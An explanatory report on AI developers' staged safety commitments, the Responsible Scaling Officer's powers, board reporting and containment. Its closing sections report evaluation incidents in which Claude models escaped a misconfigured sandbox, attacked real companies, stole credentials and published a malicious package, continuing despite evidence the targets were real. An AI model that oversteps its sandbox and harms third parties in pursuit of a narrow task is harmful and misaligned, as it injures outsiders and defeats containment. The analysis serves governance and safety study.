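# Staged safety commitments in AI labs: designated officers, board reporting and escalation of implementation failures

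## What staged safety commitments are and what accountability they call for

A staged safety commitment is an AI developer's promise to have certain safeguards in place once its models reach a stated level of capability. It is usually part of a safety framework, the developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), write their own frameworks and can change them. These promises mean little unless someone in the company is responsible for keeping them and someone more senior finds out when they are not kept.

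Developers stage their safety commitments because they cannot foresee which dangerous abilities a new model will have. More computing power improves models' general performance fairly steadily, but specific skills appear unpredictably. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in his *prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), compared this to a car industry in which any new car might turn out to have a rocket booster. Heavy safeguards on every model would burden harmless systems needlessly, but a developer that waited for proof of danger would start building its safeguards too late. The commitments are therefore conditional. If a model shows certain dangerous capabilities, the company will neither deploy it nor train a stronger one until specified safeguards are ready.

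### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish such a policy, based on an idea from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), published in 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 covered systems that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. The policy roughly defined a catastrophe as harm on the scale of, for example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model and impossible without it. Anthropic put Claude 2, its leading model at the time, at ASL-2 and thought the ASL-3 requirements might start to apply within a year or two.

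Each level came with containment measures and deployment measures. Containment measures covered the dangers of merely having a model: someone might steal its weights (the numbers it learns in training, which are most of what anyone needs to run it), or the model might escape during internal use. Deployment measures covered harm from using the model, whether by customers or employees. Anthropic was not to continue training without the required containment measures, or to use the model without the required deployment measures.

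| | ASL-2 | ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too weak or unreliable to add much to a search engine | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of self-replication |
| Containment | Security against opportunistic attackers; access to weights only for staff who need it; regular tests for ASL-3 warning signs | Security that makes theft unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states; training methods on a need-to-know basis; a definition of ASL-4 and tests for it |
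| Deployment | A public description of each significant new model; a usage policy; training to refuse harmful requests; automated detection of misuse | All ASL-2 measures, plus long attempts by world-class experts to draw out catastrophic help, which must fail; monitoring of internal and external use; prompt repair of new weaknesses |

The comparison with biosafety fails at the top of the scale. The highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist, but nobody had built an ASL-4 model, and Anthropic did not claim to know what would make one safe. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model. Much of the commitment was therefore a promise to set further commitments on time, which is harder to check than a security measure such as a lock on a server.

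### What moved a model from ASL-2 to ASL-3

A model counted as ASL-3 if it had either of two abilities, immediately or after further work costing less than 1% as much as its training. The first was the ability to raise the risk of deliberate catastrophe well above what search engines and textbooks already allow. Anthropic began with biological weapons and still had to work out the exact measure with outside experts. The second was showing early signs of replicating itself without human help, for which version 1.0 did set a numerical threshold. Anthropic listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours, such as writing a simple worm that spreads across undefended machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks, which meant three of the five. Refusals did not help a model stay below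 the threshold, because a thief could train them away for less than 1% of the original training cost.

Anthropic also had to identify a model before it reached the level of concern. It promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power that would have been needed for the same capability without better training methods) and also every three months. It aimed to set the tests to give a warning when a sixfold increase still remained before the level of concern. If a model narrowly avoided triggering the warning at one test, it would grow at most fourfold before the next test detected it, leaving a margin of about 1.5 times. The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on knowing where the level of concern lies.

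If a model triggered a test and the ASL-3 containment measures were ready, Anthropic would apply them and continue training. Otherwise, it would pause training and analyse the model. If the test proved too sensitive, the company could write better tests, but it had to amend the policy before resuming training. If the model was close to the threshold, training stayed paused until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would immediately lock down the weights, and the chief executive, the head of information security and others would decide whether to delete them.

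In practice, the thresholds were hard to apply. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, under a later version of the policy in which "ASL" no longer meant a class of models but a set of safeguards. In its announcement of the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) conceded that some models had clearly approached the thresholds but that it could not tell whether they had passed them. It said it had applied the safeguards in those cases as a precaution. When test results do not settle whether a model has passed a threshold, it matters a good deal who decides and who is told.

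### The accountability model of version 1.0

A company's board of directors supervises its managers. Directors appoint and can dismiss the chief executive and approve the largest decisions, but they do not run the business day to day, and much of what they know about it comes from the managers they supervise. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company affects, and a public purpose stated in its charter. In its *Public Benefit Report*, Anthropic (2026) gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, directors have wide discretion in balancing these interests, and members of the public cannot sue them for getting the balance wrong. Anthropic also created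 the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees hold no equity in the company and can appoint and remove a majority of its directors.

The seventh of the eight "procedural commitments" in version 1.0 created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), an employee the company would name to make sure it carried out its commitments under the policy properly. Every quarter, the officer was to report to the board and the trust on the status of implementation, "explicitly noting any deficiencies". The officer was also to give them "ad hoc updates sooner if there are any substantial implementation failures".

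The officer had to name deficiencies in the routine quarterly report, so leaving out a known gap would have broken the policy, and directors could compare one quarter's list with the next. Ad hoc updates covered what could not wait three months. But Anthropic did not define "substantial" or say how many days "sooner" meant, so the officer had to judge both while also being responsible for preventing the failure. An honest officer will manage that, but the arrangement is weakest when the failure is the officer's own, which is also when it matters most.

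Other commitments in the same list partly made up for this. Anthropic promised to share the results of its capability tests promptly with the board and the trust, which let them compare the results with the officer's account. It also promised a channel for staff to report noncompliance, anonymously if they wished, but only as part of reaching ASL-3. The board had formally approved the policy, and Anthropic said when it announced the RSP in 2023 that any changes would also need the board's approval, after consultation with the trust.

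Accountability here covers three separate questions: who does the work, who answers for it, and who can overrule decisions about it. For example, under the promise that non-state attackers should be unlikely to steal the weights of an ASL-3 model, security engineers do the work. The officer answers for it, which means having to tell the board and the trust whether it is complete. These two roles don't determine who could hold back a training run because the work is late, or who could order the run to go ahead anyway.

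Version 1.0 gives little detail on who could overrule a decision. Anthropic made the pause automatic on paper, so in principle nobody had to order it. The officer had a duty to report but no express power to stop anything. The board could amend the policy and, like any board, could instruct or replace the chief executive. Amodei told the 2023 summit that the policy was a formal directive of the board, which was ultimately accountable to the trust. That chain of accountability depends on the information passed up to the board and the trust, and the officer's report was the main regular source.

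### How the idea spread

OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic credits its own example for this. It has an interest in making that claim, though the order of events is consistent with it.

Later in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had brokered. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. These commitments are staged in Anthropic's sense, but each company sets its own thresholds, which its framework must include, for when severe risks would become intolerable without adequate mitigation. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

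In the passage on accountability, the signatories agreed to develop internal accountability and governance frameworks, keep them under review, and assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources for carrying out the other commitments. This is looser than Anthropic's text of eight months earlier. It doesn't require a named officer or reports to a board, set any interval, or specify what a company should do when a safeguard fails, so a signatory could comply by drawing up an organisation chart. Legislators have since gone further. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, counts the companies' frameworks among the foundations of the EU's AI Act and of state laws in California and New York.

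### What staging means since version 3

Until early 2026, Anthropic's safety commitment did not depend on what its rivals did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, opens with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, rewrote the policy completely. The company's main argument was that if one developer pauses while others press on with weaker protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It added that the highest safeguards might be out of any single company's reach. The research organisation RAND, for instance, had called the highest of its five security levels for model weights "currently not possible". Critics objected to the change, and Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy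 v3* that it broke promises people had relied on.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and remained the current text when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026. The policy still uses capability thresholds. It lists four, and for each it now has one column for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies and another for what the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide column alone.

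For AI that helps people with basic scientific training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's column and the industry column nearly match. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones, and expects to meet the industry standard continuously. The columns differ for AI that could automate AI research itself. The industry column calls for a strong argument that even users backed by a leading state could not use the model to cause a catastrophe, which would probably require security at about RAND's fourth level. In its own column, Anthropic promises ambitious security research projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development, and systematic tests of its models' behaviour with reports on the results. A company could do all these useful things and still fall short of the industry standard.

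Two publications have taken over much of the role of the levels. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals with target dates. Anthropic describes these goals as "not hard commitments" and grades its own progress on them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one goal to develop an in-house method of finding ways around its weapons safeguards that is at least as effective as the outside participants in its bug bounty. The company completed it on 6 October 2026, ahead of a target of 1 January 2027. In Risk Reports, published every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models and gives its reasons for going ahead despite them. Anthropic now uses the term "ASL" only as a label for safeguards that protect existing models.

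The duty to stop has shrunk accordingly. Anthropic now commits to delaying very capable models mainly in two situations: when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its rivals, or when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and that it has yet to match them. In April 2026 Anthropic spelled out that it remains free to pause at other times. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Amodei announced such a pause on 30 November 2026, halting the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up.

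These changes alter what Anthropic has to answer for. Under version 1.0, an officer could check whether each safeguard on a list was in place, and a missing one meant a pause. Under version 3.4, much depends on whether an argument about risk is strong enough, and Anthropic admits that developers may differ widely on what counts as a good argument. The officer remains and has more duties, including approving development and deployment decisions. The text no longer includes the quarterly report on implementation, but it does require a quarterly update to the board on staff reports of possible noncompliance.

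## The officer responsible for a safety framework

A designated officer is one named member of staff who is responsible for carrying out a developer's safety framework. The strength of the post depends on its powers, which can change a great deal under the same title. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), for example, began with little more than a duty to report problems and can now refuse to approve a model. This is a reason to define a designated officer by the powers of the post.

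To be useful, an officer needs at least the power to get information, for instance by ordering a test. An officer who can also rule on what the framework means helps decide which cases it covers. The power to withhold approval gives the officer a part in the decision, and influence over staff and money affects whether anyone builds the promised safeguards. It also matters who can remove the officer, because a veto gives little protection if the chief executive can replace the person who uses it.

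Anthropic is fairly explicit about most of these powers, but it leaves removal open. Version 3.4 describes the officer only as a designated member of staff. It does not specify who appoints the officer, who can remove them, how long they serve, or whether they may hold another job in the company.

### The six duties in version 3.4

Anthropic lists six duties for the officer and says the list is not complete. The first is to propose updates to the policy together with the chief executive. The board must approve the changes. Anthropic published four versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2025, then five more between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

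Some of these changes affect what the company must do later, and the officer helps both to propose the wording and to apply it. Versions 3.1 and 3.4 both revised the threshold for AI that automates AI research. In July 2026, Anthropic considered a case in which overall progress is steady or slowing but still dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. It decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend could reasonably be expected to continue rather than accelerate. The reasoning is defensible, but it also settles an open question in the way that creates fewer obligations, since a model above the threshold counts as "highly capable" and can trigger a compulsory outside review.

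Most of the officer's authority comes from approving development and deployment decisions. For a Risk Report, Anthropic's subject experts write a draft, and colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence. Trusted outsiders usually comment too. The report and comments then go to the chief executive and the officer, who make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting development or deployment plans. They promptly share their decision, the report and the internal feedback with the board and the trust.

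Anthropic does not specify what happens if Amodei and the officer disagree. The natural reading is that both must approve a release, so either can block one. Under this reading, Amodei did not need the officer's consent for the November 2026 pause that Eadicicco reported.

Both the board and the trust must also explicitly approve the Risk Report if a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is Anthropic's term for an argument that its own systems add relatively little to the dangers that other companies' AI already poses.

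Mowshowitz objects that version 3.0 contained no check that a model has to pass before release. Version 3.4 still calls for the officer's approval, but the officer no longer has a fixed list of safeguards to check first. Anthropic also releases models more often than it publishes Risk Reports. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a smaller increase in capability, the officer may have to judge whether an older report still holds.

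The officer also reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. A partnership might, for example, oblige Anthropic to run a model on another company's servers under weaker security than its own. Objecting to such a clause is far easier before anyone signs it. Anthropic uses the word "reviewing" for contracts but "approving" for releases, so the officer can presumably object to a contract but not veto it.

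The officer also oversees the implementation of the policy, including the allocation of sufficient resources. According to Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), one team tests for dangerous capabilities, another develops deployment safeguards, a third handles security, and a fourth researches alignment and stress-tests the company's own methods. A fifth team drafts the policy and coordinates its execution. The officer has to notice when one of these teams lacks the engineers to finish on time. The announcement mentions no separate budget for filling such gaps, so the officer depends on persuading whoever controls the money.

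When Anthropic first reviewed its own compliance, it found a few small lapses from the first year. Staff had completed one set of tests three days late, and nobody had made clear how or where to record changes to the placeholder tests. Standard techniques might also have improved the model's performance slightly on some tests. Anthropic judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk at most. It concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of compliance, and it advertised a new post, Head of Responsible Scaling, to coordinate the teams under the officer's policy.

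The officer also receives and addresses staff reports of possible noncompliance. Anthropic's summary of version 2.1 named only the officer as the recipient. Staff can now choose between the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the report is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

The last duty on the list is to make judgment calls on how to interpret and apply the policy. This may be the officer's most important power after approval, because version 3.4 contains several terms whose interpretation determines who gets to see or decide something. For example, Anthropic must publish an analysis of an internal model if its risks "significantly exceed" those of models already analysed. The officer approves "relevant" decisions. Board and trust approval is required if marginal risk plays a "major role".

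Anthropic lets more parties make one of these judgments. It requires outside review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version is "significantly redacted", meaning that it omits too much for a reader to meaningfully assess the conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can make that finding, and apparently any one of them is enough. The officer could therefore trigger outside review by making this finding without the chief executive's agreement.

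The text also no longer gives the officer an independent power to order tests. Version 2.1 set fixed checkpoints for testing and let the officer order a comprehensive assessment at any other time. Version 3.0 removed those checkpoints, and the current list of duties includes no equivalent right. The list is open-ended, so the officer may still be able to order tests in practice, but a written right matters most when other people would prefer not to run the test.

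### Who has held the post

Two people have held the post at Anthropic since 2023. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who was also chief technology officer, held it first and oversaw the policy's first year. In October 2024 Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, would succeed him while McCandlish focused on his work as chief technology officer. Kaplan appears to still hold the post, as Anthropic has not announced a successor.

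Both men were founders who already held another senior job when they took the role, which has advantages. Colleagues are likely to respond to a founder, and a scientist who understands how the company trains its models is harder to mislead about what a test result means. It would also be awkward for a chief executive to dismiss a co-founder for refusing to approve a release.

The disadvantages come from the same facts. A chief science officer has plenty to do besides checking whether a safeguard is ready, and presumably wants the company's research to succeed. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that, according to the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, the founders keep 50.1% of the voting power on general shareholder matters. As a founder, the person who must be willing to delay a profitable model therefore belongs to the group with the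 most control over the company, and very likely has a great deal to gain from its growth. The design relies on Kaplan's character more than one would like, though that doesn't make him a bad choice.

### Interpreter, approver and recipient of complaints

An invented case shows the weak point of the design. Suppose Anthropic has a model that its experts consider dangerous in absolute terms. The draft Risk Report gives several reasons for releasing it anyway, including that competitors' models are already nearly as dangerous. The officer decides that this reason does not play a major role, so the board and trust do not have to approve the report. The officer and the chief executive then approve the release themselves. An engineer who worked on the draft thinks the argument about competitors was decisive and files a noncompliance report.

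The officer has now interpreted the rule and made a decision under that interpretation, and is also one of the people who handle complaints about it. The engineer can avoid the officer by reporting to the other executive, and because the report concerns the officer's conduct, the engineer must also have the option of reporting to a director. This is better than a system in which every report goes to the officer. But the investigator will have to decide what "major role" means, and the policy leaves such judgment calls to the officer. An investigator who defers to the officer's interpretation will find that nobody broke the rule.

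An officer who has spent weeks on a release and concluded that it is justified will naturally read an ambiguous phrase in a way that supports that conclusion, even when acting in good faith. Most people would do the same, which is the usual reason for asking someone else to check.

People other than the officer might notice a problem. Anthropic gives the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, and the board and trust see both the report and the internal criticism of it. About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company followed its main procedural commitments. That reviewer could spot a missing board approval, but the review excludes "substantive outcomes", and how much an argument really influenced a decision is arguably a matter of substance. The company also promises regular internal reviews of implementation, but it does not specify who carries them out or require that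 they be independent of the officer.

### Doing the work and checking it

In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the responsible officer, Jared Kaplan, the final word on whether a model had stayed below the thresholds. In the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one commenter argued that the policy's "if" condition now depended on the two men's personal judgment instead of tests defined in advance, and that a chief executive has an enormous incentive to deploy.

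Another participant replied that this misread the procedure. Under version 2.0, staff first had to compile a report making an affirmative case that the model was far enough below the threshold, which the two executives then approved or rejected. The executives could not declare a dangerous model safe on their own initiative, so the participant saw their role as an additional veto. The participant also pointed out that version 1.0 had not fully specified its tests either. The critic accepted both points and withdrew those parts of the comment, but maintained that the conditions had become weaker, because the trigger in version 1.0 had at least been a test score, while the new one was the outcome of an internal process that Anthropic hardly described.

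The reply was a good one for version 2.0 but is less convincing for version 3.4, under which a Risk Report can conclude that the risk is high and explain why the benefits justify it. Mowshowitz agrees with another critic that the two executives can decide whatever they want regardless of what the reports contain, subject to the other vetoes. That seems to describe their formal powers correctly, though a decision that plainly contradicted a published report would be embarrassing.

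Large companies in other industries have a standard way of dividing responsibility for risk, which the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, promotes as the "three lines of defence" (renamed the Three Lines Model in 2020). The first line is the managers who run the business, who take risks and are responsible for controlling them. The second is specialists in risk and compliance, who advise those managers, set standards and monitor what happens. The third is internal auditors, who examine whether the managers and specialists are doing their jobs properly. The auditors report to the board, usually through its audit committee, so that management cannot filter their findings.

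Anthropic's officer fits awkwardly into this scheme. Approving a release is a management decision. Overseeing implementation and interpreting the rules is typically a compliance specialist's work, and companies often assign complaints to a more independent function. Kaplan's other job, as chief science officer, also makes him a manager. The policy does not clearly give anyone the role of internal auditor, who could tell the board that the officer had made a mistake.

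In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), the governance researcher Jonas Schuett argues that an internal auditor could discover that a company's ways of managing risk do not work, which the people who designed them may not notice or may prefer not to mention. The auditor would also give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and give staff somewhere to take their concerns outside the management chain. Schuett acknowledges that auditing slows things down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that an auditor who does not understand the subject will miss important problems. The last problem is serious in AI, where few people can tell a good test of dangerous capabilities from a poor one.

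Two proposals for Anthropic would also add checks without creating an audit department. GovAI's analysis suggests that the board should have to approve the deployment of models above a certain capability level, and argues that this would be a relatively small burden and make the company noticeably more accountable. It also warns that for the time being Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". Mowshowitz would require the agreement of the board, the trust, the chief executive and the officer for any substantial increase in capabilities, and would like some of the technical staff to have a veto too. More vetoes would not remove the conflict of roles, but they would reduce the damage from one person's wrong interpretation.

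There is a reasonable case for leaving the officer's powers concentrated. Safety measures compete with product launches for the same engineers, and a compliance specialist with no authority over research may spend months writing memos that nobody acts on. A senior scientist can get the engineers reassigned. Technical knowledge matters more now that the policy depends on arguments about risk instead of lists of controls, because an officer who cannot follow the argument can only check whether somebody has written one. If several people shared the job, each might also more easily assume that another was responsible.

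This is a good argument about who should run the programme, but it does not show that the same person should also be the main judge of whether the programme followed its own rules. Anthropic could keep a powerful scientist as officer and still have someone who reports only to the board review that officer's interpretations, say twice a year. This would add some delay and one or two expensive salaries, which seems a small burden for a company that asks the public to trust its judgment about catastrophic risk.

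### How other developers divide the decision

Other developers mostly give the job to groups or to existing executives. According to Stokel-Walker, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) assesses models' risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or his designee decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The SAG has no veto, but the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which sits above the chief executive, can require OpenAI to stop a release.

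OpenAI also has a head of preparedness, who leads the technical work on severe risks. The post has changed hands more often than Anthropic's. OpenAI moved the first head, Aleksander Madry, to other work in July 2024, and Altman advertised for a new one in December 2025. The head of preparedness has much of the technical responsibility that Anthropic's officer has, but not the officer's power to make decisions jointly.

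OpenAI thus separates risk assessment from the release decision more cleanly than Anthropic does, so the people who evaluate the risk do not have to defend a release that they approved themselves. But they have less power, because Altman can release a model against their advice, whereas Amodei apparently needs the officer's agreement. OpenAI's arrangement is safer if the main concern is an officer who has grown too close to the product, while Anthropic's is safer if the concern is a chief executive in a hurry, at least until the SSC intervenes.

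Anthropic's rule also may not settle a dispute. Stokel-Walker found that the company's prospectus did not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told him that he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate to defer to the board. The RSP gives the final say to the chief executive and the officer, but it is a voluntary policy that the board can change.

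Google DeepMind relies on councils. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reached an alert threshold, bodies such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council or Google's Trust and Compliance Council reviewed and approved the response plan. A council can bring together more kinds of expertise than one officer, and its members can challenge each other. But outsiders cannot easily tell which member was responsible for a bad decision, or even which council made it.

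xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took nearly the opposite approach in its risk management framework of August 2025. It announced its intention to designate a "risk owner" for each area, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with responsibility for proactively reducing that risk. This makes it clear whom to ask about a particular danger. It is less helpful for a decision to release, where someone has to weigh all the dangers together, and responsibility for a risk is not the same thing as power over a launch.

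Meta, Microsoft and Amazon left the decision with senior management in the frameworks they published in February 2025. At Meta, research and product teams examine the remaining risk, with reviewers from other fields where necessary, and a leadership team approves the model or asks for more tests or safeguards. Amazon's evaluators report any model that exceeds a critical threshold to the senior vice president responsible for its development, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders must then approve the safeguards before deployment. Reporting to all three is a simple precaution against the result reaching only the executive who most wants to launch the model.

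| Developer and date of framework | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Internal experts who draft the Risk Report | Chief executive and RSO together | Board; board and trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | SAG | Chief executive or a delegate | SSC |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Teams that prepare the response plan | Review councils | Ordinary management chain |
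| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams, other reviewers | A leadership team | Ordinary management chain |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff who evaluate the model | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Ordinary management chain and board |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Evaluation team | Senior leadership | Ordinary management chain |

Microsoft comes closest to what Schuett recommends. Its framework falls under the company's existing corporate governance, which includes independent internal audit and board oversight. An old and very large company already has an internal audit department and can add AI to the areas it covers. Its auditors may not know enough about frontier models to find a serious mistake, though, and a company like Anthropic, with far more specialists in the subject, might find it easier to recruit someone who does.

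## Responsibility for containment

Anthropic's officer oversees containment, but other people do most of the work, some of them at other organisations. Containment covers two jobs that have little in common from day to day, and a company can do one well and the other badly. The first is protecting model weights from theft. The second is keeping a running model inside the environment its operators gave it, which might be a single isolated machine or a network with certain systems off limits.

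Protecting model weights is ordinary computer security applied to an unusually valuable file. The threat comes from people, such as criminals, spies or dishonest employees, and lasts as long as the file exists. The job usually belongs to the chief information security officer, the executive in charge of protecting a company's systems and data, because a thief could get in through almost any part of the company. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report has one part on the security of model weights and another on monitoring the company's models in internal use.

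A running model may itself cause harm by trying to complete its task in ways nobody intended. The usual precaution is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with few or no outside connections. The right boundary varies by experiment, because the model's internet access, the tools it can use and what its instructions permit all affect what the experiment measures. The teams that run training and evaluations therefore tend to set the boundary, or outside contractors do if they build the test. A security department can supply a strong sandbox but may not know that someone is about to connect it to the internet.

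The jobs of containing a model and protecting its weights overlap. A model that escaped its sandbox might reach the systems that hold the weights, and a thief who had the weights could run the model without any containment.

### Security work and its blind spot

When Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it announced organisational controls that included approval by several people for access to model weights, an executive risk council and regular audits. Requiring several approvals prevents one careless or dishonest employee from getting access alone. A risk council lets senior managers decide which security risks the company will accept, and audits check whether staff follow the rules. These controls suit a file that few people need to use, but they are harder to apply to an evaluation that a research team runs thousands of times, with a slightly different set-up each month.

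According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company's security team directed a company-wide security effort from early April 2026 because it had concluded that Anthropic's exposure was growing faster than its defences. The new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that older methods of access control and monitoring could not handle. The effort took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

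Among other things, Anthropic cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems containing model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Its security department borrowed 150 engineers, so the company evidently took the matter seriously. But by Anthropic's own account, the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those in other organisations' environments. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

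### The incidents reported on 30 July

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company then began reviewing its own records for similar incidents on 23 July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and had identified three incidents by the next day. The review covered 141,006 evaluation runs, and in six of them a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

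All six runs used an environment built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cybersecurity abilities. The models were attempting capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a fictional target to retrieve a hidden piece of information. They ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models, because the purpose was to measure what the models could do. Anthropic's prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with Irregular.

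The most serious harm came from Claude Opus 4.7. In four runs it attacked a real company that happened to share a name with the fictional target, and obtained credentials and access to a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one that belonged to a security company, whose infrastructure the model then entered. An internal research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

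It is hard to say who was responsible for keeping the environment isolated from the internet. Irregular provided the environment, so it was probably best placed to notice an open connection. Anthropic supplied models with reduced safeguards and told them in the prompt that there was no connection. The arrangement was safe only if this was true, and each party apparently relied on the other for that. Anthropic acknowledged that carefully checking every route to the internet beforehand, or monitoring the runs, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

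Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with a blameless postmortem, the engineering practice of investigating a failure without blaming individuals so that people describe their mistakes freely. This is a good way to learn what happened and a decent way to treat a contractor. But it does not establish who at Anthropic was supposed to check Irregular's network, and quite possibly nobody was.

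OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that its models had also reached the internet through a misconfiguration at the same contractor, Irregular, and that one had exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. Irregular had told OpenAI about this on 29 July. Because a contractor's mistakes can affect every developer that uses it, each developer has good reason to do its own checks.

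A rival's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review. Anthropic called the review proactive, and the two affected organisations it initially managed to reach had indeed noticed nothing. However, the first search was incomplete. In August, while collecting transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed. These transcripts revealed a fourth incident. It had happened in January 2026, during another of the same partner's tests, and the model was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The earliest known incident had therefore gone undetected for more than half a year. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training, and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

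### Bad network or bad behaviour

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed, and this changed who was responsible. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written in their reasoning that the real systems were part of a simulation. If that fully explained the incidents, whoever configures test environments would be responsible for the fix. Anthropic later decided that it had been wrong to make such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what it wrote. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and partly to recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task.

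The evidence for this is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from points in the original transcript and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the environment was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had originally stopped by itself continued the attack in most of the reruns. In a simulated exercise with no legitimate solution, two newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. This is a real improvement, but not enough to justify relying on a model's restraint in place of a closed network.

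Responsibility therefore extends to the teams that train the models. Anthropic trains them partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks in artificial environments. A badly built environment can reward cheating. To study the effect, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments with such flaws. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it misbehaved more than several public models or the same model before this training. Anthropic suspects that flaws left in its ordinary training contributed to the summer's incidents, though it did not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

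Each training environment at Anthropic has a staff owner. In April 2026 the company froze changes to these environments for about a month because staff were producing them faster than its systems could vet them. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before anyone could train on it again. Some flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Those reviewers were, in effect, making containment decisions, and Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

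### The incident reported on 4 August

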